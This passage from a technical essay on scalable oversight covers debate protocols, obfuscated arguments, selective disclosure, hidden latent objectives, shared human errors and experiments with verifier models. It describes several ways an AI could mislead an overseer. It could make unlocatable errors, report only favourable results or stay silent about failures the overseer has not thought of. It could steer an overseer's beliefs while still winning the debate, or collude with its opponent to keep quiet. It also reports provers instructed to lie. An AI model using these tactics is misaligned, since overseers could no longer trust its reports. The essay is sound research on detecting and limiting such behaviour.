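is true, because the opponent can tell that there is an error somewhere. But X₀eᵢ is false for every i, and the same goes for the prover and the overseer. All three implicitly know e₇₀₀, since x₀ and f determine every correct number on the list. In Soysal's model, the overseer could know that step 700 was wrong without knowing that any step was wrong. Here the debaters have the opposite problem.

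A model that limits only the overseer treats the opponent as logically omniscient. Such an opponent would explicitly know e₇₀₀ and name that step at once, so the model predicts that the overseer will always catch the error. With the real opponent, a single named step exposes the error once in 1,024 debates, so the model makes oversight look about a thousand times more effective than it is. To avoid this mistake, the modeller has to give each debater its own knowledge algorithm and check whether any of these algorithms returns "Yes" for some eᵢ.

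### Giving probabilities instead of naming a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. It becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover decides which claim to examine next. For a yes-or-no question, the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is "yes".
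2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim in turn. A random draw with that probability marks the sub-claim true or false, and the estimator can take earlier draws into account. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, then turns the marks into a verdict on the claim.
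4. The prover gains points if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the parties repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining sub-claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from that judgement.

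The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the human judgement at the end counts most. The prover also gets a small starting reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

The estimator can now deal with the error nobody can locate. It says that the result is certainly false and that exactly one of the 1,024 steps is wrong, with each equally likely. The prover has to pick a step and bet that the estimator is too pessimistic about it. The prover wins 1,023 times out of 1,024, but it gains only 1/1,024 of a point for each win and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point when it picks the flawed step, so on average it gains nothing.

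### Stability and nine independent tests

But a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all 1,024 steps are correct. It then calls the true result false, though its probability for each step is off by only 1/1,024, so the honest prover has almost no error to expose. The prover therefore needs arguments that small changes in probability cannot overturn.

A split into sub-claims is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each sub-claim changes the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε. For a list of 1,024 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,024. The constant K in doubly efficient debate measures something similar.

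Independent evidence gives a much smaller ρ. Suppose the main claim is that a water filter removes lead, and the parties agree to accept it if most of nine laboratory tests support it. Six do. To reverse the majority, at least two of those six must be marked as failures in the same draw. If each is marked wrongly with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong marks among the six is at most 6ε. The probability of two or more is therefore at most 3ε, so ρ is 3.

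Suppose the debate splits once, a human then judges one test, and the stakes triple each round. The starting reward is 1/9 of a point, the verdict is worth up to 1/3, and the human judgement up to 1. If the estimator is honest, the prover earns 1/9.

The estimator could avoid the 1/9 loss by calling the true claim certainly false, but it would lose more than it saved. If it then gives honest probabilities for the tests, the verdict contradicts it and it loses 1/3. To get a false verdict every time, it must mark at least two of the six good tests as failures in every draw, which makes it wrong by at least 1/3 per test on average. The prover picks the test with the largest error, so the estimator loses at least 1/3 when the human judges that test.

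The table shows what the prover can expect, with the same stakes, if the estimator plays its best reply.

| Prover's argument | Estimator's best reply | Prover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| True, supported by six of nine tests | The truth | 1/9 |
| True, with 1,024 steps that must all be correct | "One step is wrong, and I can't say which" | 1/1,024 |
| False, with one wrong step that nobody can locate | "One step is wrong, and I can't say which" | 0 |

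The protocol removes the incentive to make the obfuscated argument, but a prover gets almost as little reward for making the fragile true argument. Raising the stakes by a factor of 1,024 per round would protect the honest prover's starting reward, but that reward would be less than a millionth of a point.

Barnes made a similar criticism in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The 2020 experiments had raised the question of how to tell complicated honest arguments from dishonest ones, and an overseer could already avoid accepting lies by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

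### The main theorem

Let V be the prover's total payoff, E[V] its average, and d the number of times the prover splits a claim. In the form that the proof uses, the theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and every split is ρ-stable, an honest prover can ensure that E[V] ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator for which E[V] ≤ Pr(the prover's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

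η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. In the filter example, ρ is 3 and d is 1, so an honest prover earns at least 1/9. If we ignore η, a prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can earn at most 0.6/9, so it has a reason to get more of them right.

Soundness does not depend on stability. If a dishonest prover makes an unstable argument full of sub-claims that nobody can settle, the estimator can still respond well without determining which of them are true. It only needs to assign them probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, because the prover gains only by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

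The difference in payoff also has to be large enough to detect during training. For an argument of nᶜ steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtain a difference of about 1/n. If n is 1,000 and c is 2, a flaw affects the outcome of about one debate in 1,000, compared with one in a million if the opponent guesses where to look.

### What the guarantee costs

The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. In the theorem it is a circuit that can call on the prover's abilities at every gate, and its size is at most proportional to

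q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²

where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. For nine sub-claims, q × 2^(2q) is already about 2.4 million. The error η must also be smaller than the difference in payoff, which is about 1/n, so dividing by η² multiplies the size by more than n². Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this comparable to the prover's effort because q stays fixed as questions get longer, but the fixed factor is large.

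The proof also does not provide a practical way to find the estimator. It starts with an estimator that assigns every answer equal probability and repeatedly corrects it wherever the prover could tell its probabilities from the truth. The finished estimator is fairly small, but each correction requires the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable here and has asked researchers to prove it or find a counterexample.

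Training would have to find a good estimator by other means. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, so their result is evidence about how hard the protocol is to train, not about whether it stops obfuscation.

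The guarantee also applies only on average, so in equilibrium the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, but not necessarily every one. UK AISI points out that learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, whereas an advanced AI might be able to choose which questions it gets wrong.

Independent evidence is the hardest requirement to confirm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each human judgement in an argument has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence, a prover can make the argument stable by taking a majority vote among them. Suppose each of nine tests has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If all nine tests used the same faulty instrument, the majority could be wrong 10% of the time, and the overseer could not tell from the nine results which case applied.

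Asking more questions about individual tests would not reveal this. The overseer needs to know how the tests were produced, for example who ran them and with what equipment. A mistake here also threatens safety, because a majority vote among dependent tests can make a false claim look well supported. An unstable argument, by contrast, only deprives an honest prover of its reward.

An argument with good evidence may still depend on a single step that could be wrong. In AISI's example, an AI first spells out what a vague question means and then presents evidence. If it misreads the question, all of the evidence supports the wrong conclusion.

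### Picking sub-claims by how much they matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and marks each one true or false. The opponent calculates ρ for this split, and if ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one. A human judges the last sub-claim.

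To calculate ρ, the opponent gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Complexity theorists call this number the fractional block sensitivity, and it matches the ρ in the definition of stability.

For the water filter, the opponent gives each of the six supporting tests a weight of 1/2, because any two errors among them could reverse the majority. The weights add up to 3. If the prover's claim is false, at least two of the six marks must be false, so a random pick finds a false mark with probability at least 2/6 = 1/3, or 1/ρ. The opponent does not need to know anything about the tests themselves.

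Li and colleagues contrast this with a prover who says that 50 of 99 papers support its claim. One wrong paper would reverse that majority, so ρ is 50. Unless the limit is at least 50, the prover loses for making such a fragile argument, even if all 50 papers are sound.

If the claim is false, the prover loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose ρ is 3 and the prover splits each claim into nine sub-claims, through five levels, so that the full argument has 9⁵ = 59,049 claims at the bottom. One debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/243, so about 730 debates, each ending in one human judgement, are enough to catch it 95% of the time. Doubly efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through all 59,049 claims.

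This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, and they hold for each question, not just on average. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so the opponent no longer needs a special reply to each dishonest prover. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The honest prover still has to find a stable argument and be able to answer every sub-claim in it.

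They also prove that no protocol can do much better if the parties can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. Suppose an honest opponent and an overseer see the whole argument and ask for m judgements between them. However they choose their questions, some pattern of errors would reverse the conclusion, and they would notice it with probability at most m/ρᵈ.

We can apply this bound to the slow simulation by treating each run as a judgement. The list of 1,024 steps has a ρ of 1,024 and needs one split, so ten runs give a probability of at most 10/1,024. Halving the list ten times does not help, because each halving has a ρ of 2 and 2¹⁰ is also 1,024. No protocol can therefore guarantee better odds here than the overseer's spot checks, although an opponent with a good hunch about which steps are doubtful might do better in practice.

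Shamir's single-prover method avoids this kind of limit because it uses the formula behind a calculation, not just its outputs. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, because that would require something like reading the code behind it. They leave open whether an opponent that can solve the same problems as the prover could exploit the prover's limits.

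### When both AIs know the same things

The two AIs in the slow simulation had learned the same shortcut, so they made the same mistake at step 700. An opponent trained on different data might have predicted that step correctly and pointed to the prover's mistake.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, calculates how much difference such private knowledge makes. The analysis represents what each AI knows as a set of directions in space, and the standard for a good answer as one more direction. An AI's best possible score, from 0 to 1, depends on how much of that direction its knowledge covers. Let a be the best score of the stronger AI on its own, and let b measure the relevant knowledge that only the other AI has. Debate then raises the best score by

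√(a² + b²) − a

If the AIs know the same things, b is 0 and debate adds nothing. When a is 0.8, debate raises the score by about 0.006 if b is 0.1 and by about 0.025 if b is 0.2, so doubling a small amount of private knowledge makes the gain about four times as large. If b is 0.6, the gain is 0.2, which could well justify the extra work of a debate.

These formulas assume that debaters always reach the best answer their combined knowledge allows. Young also shows that this assumption can fail when a good answer needs private knowledge from both AIs. Each may hold back if the reward for winning is larger than the gain from combining what they know.

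Young compares debate with a single AI that improves its answers by criticising them against a set of principles. That comparison leaves out a major reason for having an opponent, which is that the prover may lie. A copy of the prover knows nothing the prover doesn't, but if both know that step 700 is wrong and the prover hides it, the copy can still point it out. Using identical AIs is a problem mainly when there are errors that neither can see.

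By contrast, the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate relies on an estimator that can use all of the prover's abilities. An estimator that lacked some of the prover's knowledge might give probabilities that the prover could exploit. The safest opponent would therefore have access to the prover's abilities and some different knowledge of its own.

### Proving honesty instead of correctness

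All of these protocols reward the prover for correct answers. If a question has no stable argument, or the prover cannot answer all the sub-claims, the theorems do not guarantee that it will give even its best guess.

UK AISI has proposed aiming for honesty instead of correctness. It considers honesty necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and this weaker target might allow protocols that need less stability and less computing power. Under AISI's first attempt at a definition, an AI is honest if no small circuit with access to the AI's abilities can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. If a circuit could do this, the AI would have had the means to recognise its mistakes.

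Suppose an AI gets 900 out of 1,000 questions right. If a small program that uses the AI's own abilities can flag 80 of the 100 wrong answers but only 45 of the 900 right ones, the AI fails the test. If every such program flags right and wrong answers at about the same rate, the AI passes despite its 100 wrong answers.

In the terms used for the overseer, an AI is correct if its answers agree with what it implicitly knows, and honest as long as they agree with what it can work out. AISI's proposal does not make this translation. The prover in the slow simulation is dishonest because it defends a result it can tell is wrong. If it had no sign that anything was wrong, it could report the same false result and still be honest, and the overseer would have to find the error at step 700 some other way.

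## Checking for misleading truths and for errors in human judgement

An AI can mislead an overseer without making a false claim. Suppose a city will build a flood barrier only if it would hold in most of five kinds of storm. An AI simulates each storm in a calculation of 1,024 steps. The barrier holds in two storms and fails in three, but the AI reports only the two successes. An opponent disputes both reports, the overseer checks one step of each, and both steps pass. The overseer correctly accepts both reports, but if it takes the two results as typical, it will approve a barrier that should not be built.

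Soundness does not help here, because both of the AI's claims are true. For the same reason, there is no detectable lie.

### Rules for hearing part of a case

*Debates and Decisions*, by the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), describes a similar problem that does not involve AI. A listener must choose between two outcomes on the basis of five equally important facts. Each fact favours one outcome, and the listener wants the outcome that most of the facts favour. Two debaters know all five facts. They cannot lie, but each presents only facts that help its own side, and the listener has time for just two arguments.

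In the barrier example, the facts are the results for the five storms. The AI wants the barrier built whatever the results, and the opponent wants it rejected. There are 32 possible patterns of success and failure, and the number that lead to the wrong decision depends on the rules:

| Rule | Patterns decided wrongly, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The AI wins if it shows any two successes | 10 |
| Each side names one storm at the same time (best version) | 5 |
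| The AI wins if it shows two successes among storms 1, 2 and 3, or successes in both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| The AI names one storm, then the opponent names one (best version) | 3 |

The first rule fails whenever the barrier holds in exactly two storms, which happens in ten patterns. The third rule requires the same amount of evidence but divides the storms into two groups, storms 1 to 3 and storms 4 and 5, and both successes must come from the same group. A barrier that holds in three storms always passes, because at least two of those storms are in the same group. A barrier that holds in only two storms passes if they are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. The error rate is therefore 12.5% under the third rule, compared with 31% under the first.

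In one version of the best rule for taking turns, if the AI names storm 1, the opponent can win only by answering with storm 2, and if the AI names storm 3, only by answering with storm 4. Storms 1 and 3 matter equally, but neither is an adequate answer to the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has a pair like this. This happens because a reply also reveals which replies the opponent could not make.

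People seem to reason similarly. In one survey, 58 students imagined arguing about which of two television channels was better, using an expert's report for each weekday. The other side had cited Tuesday's report. About 69% thought Wednesday's report would be a better answer than Thursday's, although both were equally favourable. Citing Thursday's report instead would suggest that Wednesday's favoured the other side.

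Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three facts that it claims are in its favour, and the second wins if it can show that one of them is not. If a barrier holds in at least three storms, the first debater can list three of them and win. If it holds in two or fewer, any list of three includes a failure, which the second debater can point out. The rule works because the AI now has to make a claim that is false whenever the barrier is bad. The overseer can settle that claim with a single halving debate about one storm.

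Without an opponent, the overseer does worse. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a listener who hears one speaker and can check one fact. Suppose there are only three storms, a barrier is good if it holds in at least two, and all eight patterns of success and failure are equally likely. The best fixed rule gets two patterns wrong, an error rate of 25%. The overseer can instead ask the AI to name two successes and check one of them at random. A good barrier always passes, and a barrier that holds in exactly one storm passes half the time. There are three such patterns, so the error rate is 1.5/8, or about 19%, and no rule does better.

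They also find a limit on the listener's error rate in cases with two facts. Let δ be the probability that the speaker's request is justified. A listener who always refuses is wrong with probability δ. A listener who asks for both facts and checks one at random accepts every justified request and at most half of the others, so it is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. At least one of these numbers is always 1/3 or less, so the best rule's error rate is never above 1/3. In some problems it is exactly 1/3.

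### Possibilities nobody mentions

All these rules assume the overseer knows which facts exist. An overseer who knows there are five storms can ask about the three the AI left out, or treat its silence about them as bad news.

Economists have worked out how far the second response can go. Suppose hotels have ratings from one to five stars, all equally common, and can reveal or hide them but not fake them. Five-star hotels reveal theirs, so a hidden rating must be four or less. Four-star hotels then do better by revealing theirs too, and so on down, until only one-star hotels hide theirs and a buyer who understands this can infer every hotel's rating correctly.

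The argument fails if the buyer has never heard of ratings. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) applies awareness logic to a similar sale and assumes that a buyer unaware of a rating does not change their beliefs when the seller hides it. Suppose this buyer thinks any unfamiliar hotel is average, about three stars. Hotels with four or five stars will show their ratings, while hotels with one or two will hide theirs and pass for average.

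Holliday gives the example of an investor who wrongly believes a firm is profitable. The investor has checked the firm carefully but has never thought of the kind of sophisticated fraud it is committing. Someone who had thought of that kind of fraud might realise that none of the checks ruled it out.

Awareness sets, which contain the statements an agent is able to consider, can describe an AI that exploits such a gap. Let r be the statement that long waves can make the barrier's gates resonate until they break. Suppose that the design documents imply r and that the overseer has them, but has no concept of resonance. Then:

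- Kr is true, because r holds in every world that fits the overseer's information.
- Xr is false, because r is not in the overseer's awareness set.
- The overseer does not explicitly know that it is missing r, because the statement "I do not know r" contains the same concept.

The AI reports correct results for all five storms and never mentions resonance. A sound knowledge algorithm cannot mark any of those reports as false. It would not return "?" for r either, because it returns "?" only in answer to a question, and nobody has asked about r. Giving the overseer more checks would not help, because it would use them to check the storm results.

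The awareness sets and the definition of explicit knowledge come from Fagin and Halpern. Treating an AI's silence as a strategy and comparing the effects of that silence with soundness are adaptations of their logic.

A second speaker can add to the overseer's awareness set by mentioning a new possibility. Once an opponent says that the gates might resonate, r is in the set, and the overseer can ask for evidence or have the two AIs debate it. But the opponent must first think of resonance, and two AIs with the same training may both have missed it. The rules must also let the opponent raise new possibilities. In the halving debate, the opponent can only dispute steps in the prover's calculation, and those steps are all correct.

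The overseer can get around the second problem by asking the AI to claim that its list of possible failures is complete. An AI that knows about resonance must then either mention it or lie, and an opponent can refute the lie with one example. Like the rule about listing three storms, this turns an omission into a false claim. The method still depends on an opponent that knows the example and gains by giving it. Both AIs might prefer to stay silent if, for instance, the overseer would respond to the example by taking work away from them.

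Economic models give different results for how much an opponent helps, because their assumptions about what the opponent knows differ. One model in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) has senders who can withhold evidence but not fake it. Suppose the barrier has a safety score that both AIs know. The overseer wants it built if the score is above 0, while the prover wants it built if the score is above −4. A prover on its own can mislead the overseer only when the score is between −4 and 0. An opponent who wants every barrier below 0 rejected will reveal the score in exactly those cases, so the overseer makes no mistakes.

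In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), each sender has separate evidence. If disclosure has no cost, a sender reveals the same evidence whether or not there is a second sender. Under these conditions, an opponent can add what it knows but does not make the prover reveal more. AISI lists how debate interacts with an AI's choice of what to reveal as an open problem, and asks under what assumptions debate would fail.

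### Winning the debate with a second aim

Even when the overseer asks the right question and gets the right answer, there may be many ways to argue for that answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what an AI could do with this freedom. They call their framework strategic interactive oversight. It gives the AI two objectives:

- The **task objective**, Φ, measures what the protocol is meant to evaluate, such as whether the AI wins the debate.
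- The **latent objective**, Ψ, measures some other effect of the conversation on what the overseer sees.

The AI tries to maximize the average of Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight it gives to the second aim, Ψ. It considers only strategies whose average task score is above an acceptable level γ.

In one example, an AI has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It could use evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, even though the overseer never asked about the cause. The verdict that the bridge is unsafe would still be correct.

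Holland and colleagues then prove results for the version of doubly efficient debate in which the prover estimates how people would answer each question. The latent objective is to reveal something about a hidden yes-or-no question. They measure this in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with even odds. Let Δ be how far the prover shifts its estimates from the honest ones, T the number of rounds, and h the overseer's initial uncertainty about the hidden question. For a suitable number of samples, the amount revealed is at least proportional to

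h × min(1, Δ² × T)

Doubling the bias therefore makes this lower bound four times as large, and doubling the number of rounds makes it twice as large, until it levels off. (The paper's discussion has Δ in place of Δ², but the theorem and its proof have the square.)

Small biases hardly affect the verdict. The theorem covers any bias Δ below 1/(16d), where d is 150 for the most stable calculations. The limit for those is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 of a percentage point, which is well below the 1/600 that the overseer tolerates when it checks a disputed estimate. If the calculation, run honestly, would return "yes" 70% of the time, a prover with a bias below the limit wins between 68.8% and 71.3% of debates against an honest opponent. If the bias is much larger, the opponent notices and the prover starts to lose.

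The window matters mainly in very long debates. At the window's upper edge, Δ² × T is about 0.0002 for 1,024 rounds, so the theorem does not establish appreciable disclosure in our example. Δ² × T would reach 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. But the protocol is meant for long debates, since it saves no human work on short ones.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the opponent claim that the prover's estimates have drifted in one direction over the last W rounds, even if no single estimate is far enough off to challenge on its own. Averaging over many rounds makes a small, steady bias easier to detect. An unbiased prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. If the bias is at least 1/(d√W), the prover wins at most one debate in 150.

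The check is expensive for the overseer. To catch a bias of 1/2,400, W must be at least 256. The overseer then has to survey people about all 256 rounds, with

192 × d² × log(100W)

answers for each, or about 44 million. The total is about 11 billion human answers, compared with 20 million for an ordinary challenge. The debaters do no extra sampling.

Holland and colleagues say that the check limits only the strategy they studied and does not make transcripts confidential. Their theorem also concerns how much the overseer could learn about the hidden question, not whether it ends up believing something false. If neglected maintenance really did damage the bridge, the hint would be accurate. They suggest another latent objective, based on how close the overseer's beliefs are to those the AI wants it to have, but prove nothing about it. The theorem therefore shows that an AI can pursue a second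 aim while the overseer still reaches a correct verdict, but not how well the AI could use this to mislead.

### When people share the same mistake

Debate protocols that consult people treat human answers as the standard of truth. If most people misjudge a question, the protocol will reliably reach the verdict that follows from their mistake. Asking more people removes random errors but not shared ones. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

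Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found errors of this kind when they asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the answers were usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. On average, the research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. Overall, participants ended up wrong on about a quarter of the questions.

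*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation during training concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

A post from UK AISI, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, measured over some distribution μ. This is weaker than assuming that people are always right, and it does not require anyone to know which questions they get wrong.

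The opponent can then choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ, and whenever people are asked one of those questions during the debate, it can replace their answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that still succeeds under every such set of errors. An overseer can hold one debate about a claim and another about its denial. If the prover can't win either, human errors could change the answer, and the overseer should report that it is uncertain.

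Suppose a person judges each of the water filter's nine laboratory tests, of which it passed six. The claim survives if the opponent can replace only one judgement, because most of the results are still passes. If the opponent can replace two, the overseer should report uncertainty, because two errors are enough to reverse the majority.

The number of answers the opponent can replace depends on μ. Suppose μ gives equal weight to a million ordinary questions and ε is 0.1%, so the opponent can replace the answers to 1,000 of them. If our calculation uses people's answers to 1,024 of these questions, the opponent can replace nearly all of those answers, and hardly any argument would still hold. A commenter on the post similarly worried that the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of all answers.

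If μ covered only the 1,024 questions in this debate, the opponent could replace just one. But then the assumption would be much stronger. A low error rate on ordinary questions would not justify it, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that people answer badly. The overseer can at least observe which questions trained debaters ask, but it may not know the distribution of ordinary ones.

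The opponent's set of questions is also too large to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of the opponent at the start and asking it, for each question, whether the answer should be rejected. The overseer can test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it does not reject too many. However, the copy would have to work out in advance which errors matter. An opponent with limited computing power is also limited to sets of errors that it can describe efficiently, and the post leaves open what guarantee would remain.

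Someone still has to choose ε, and another commenter pointed out that many of the questions people would be asked have no known right answers to compare theirs with. One reply suggested estimating the error rate by giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, although such a team may share the blind spots of the people it checks. Another suggested raising ε until the AI stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. That would find the strictest setting that still allows useful work, but people's real error rate could be higher than that setting.

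## Testing the model on people and language models

To test a model of an overseer, the modeller should write down the model's predictions before seeing any data. Otherwise it is too easy to adjust the model until it fits the data.

### Predictions to write down first

In the 1,024-step calculation, an overseer who checks m steps at random should miss a single wrong step with probability 1 − m/1,024. A more capable AI should be no better at getting the error past the overseer, because it writes its list before it learns which steps will be checked. If it does do better, either the checks were not random or the AI made them harder to carry out correctly.

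An overseer that only reads arguments and judges whether they are convincing has no such protection. We expect it to accept more false claims as the prover gets better at arguing.

People also make mistakes when they check things. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, add these mistakes to the theory of interactive proofs. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

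1 − c(1 − q)

and the bound for several checks is the product of the bounds for each. A true claim passes n checks with probability at least cⁿ, provided the AI always supplies what the person needs. More checks therefore let fewer false claims through but give true claims more chances to fail.

In one illustration, q is 0.2, and c starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check. The overseer wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. The bounds guarantee both limits for reviews of 2 to 11 checks.

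Sometimes no number of checks will both reliably catch faulty answers and reliably pass good ones. Suppose a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time, correctly in 90% of cases. To reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, the organiser must require it to pass more than 300 checks. But a good schedule is guaranteed only a 12% chance of passing even 20.

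Several easy checks can also be safer than one thorough check. To confirm that two matrices A and B multiply to C, a person could do the whole multiplication, or pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which exposes a wrong C at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for the same total effort. Multiplying directly lets a wrong answer through at most 6.2% of the time, because the person may make a mistake, while five quick checks do so at most 3.3% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is, and halving the assumed difficulty of the multiplication lowers its error bound to 3.4%. Nobody has measured c for people reviewing an AI's claims.

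### A smaller model questions a liar

Zhang and colleagues also ran tests in which language models played both parts. The prover was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. For each question, the researchers gave the prover the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one. The verifier did not know this. In each of up to 12 rounds, it could accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest part of the argument.

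The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In a second test, the researchers also told the prover to keep up a convincing defence and said that the verifier was a smaller model. The verifier then accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The dialogue method and the runs in which nobody told the prover to lie come from *Trust but Verify* (2026). The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. The last two rows use 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set.

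| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
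| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the harder set, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* warns that a language model may miss flaws, or reject good arguments, when a subject is near the limit of its competence.

Haiku also accepted honest mistakes on GPQA Diamond more often than deliberate lies, probably because the liar had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including easy ones, while the honest mistakes were all on questions hard enough for Sonnet to get wrong. The rates of 6% and 9% therefore depend heavily on the questions, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the lying tests on the harder set.

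These rates also don't measure soundness, which has to hold for every strategy a prover might use, because the tests covered only two. Even for the strategic liar, 18 successes in 198 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 14%. The verifier chose its challenges freely, so no one knows how likely each challenge was to expose a false answer.

According to *Trust but Verify*, if a false claim gets through each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q = 0.8, the bound for 12 rounds is about 7%, close to the measured rates. But both lying tests had a limit of 12 rounds, so they cannot show whether the rate falls this way as rounds are added. A prover that had found a blind spot in the verifier might get through every round.

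For some tasks, a proof can replace the measurement. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) tests AI agents on six families of tasks in which the verifier provably accepts a false claim less than once in 2²³ (about 8.4 million) tries. Showing this by experiment with 95% confidence would require testing about 25 million false claims and seeing none accepted.

### Leaving the logic to a solver

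*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work between a language model and a solver, a program that checks logical formulas. The language model answers small factual questions about what an AI agent did, and the solver works out what follows from the answers.

In one example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The language model extracts the dates and prices. The solver confirms that 750 is less than 800 and finds that the hotel starts a day too early.

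To detect deception, FormalJudge uses 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent's tools reported an error. One of its rules classifies an agent as deceptive if a tool failed and the agent gave a full answer without mentioning the failure.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with Qwen-2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each size served as both judge and agent, making 16 pairs. Each agent size had 200 deceptive and 200 honest records.

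| Judge | Accuracy on 7B agents | Accuracy on 72B agents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 78–85% | 62–71% |
| FormalJudge | 91–96% at every agent size | 91–96% at every agent size |

With FormalJudge, even the 7B judge was right about 72B agents more than 90% of the time. The logicians' definitions suggest why, although Zhou and colleagues do not use them. The solver makes the overseer logically omniscient about a short list of facts, so it draws every conclusion that follows from them. A more persuasive agent gains little, because the judge never has to weigh the agent's argument as a whole. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to facts that the overseer got wrong or left off the list. If the overseer gave 15 independent answers, each with a 99% chance of being right, all 15 would be right only 86% of the time.

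The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works. To produce deceptive records, the researchers broke the agents' tools and counted an agent as deceptive if it gave a full answer without admitting the failure, which is almost exactly the rule FormalJudge applies. On two other benchmarks, about unsafe actions and broken constraints, the standard was a majority vote of three leading models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus also serving as judge, FormalJudge agreed with that vote 64–84% of the time, compared with 53–74% for a plain language-model judge.

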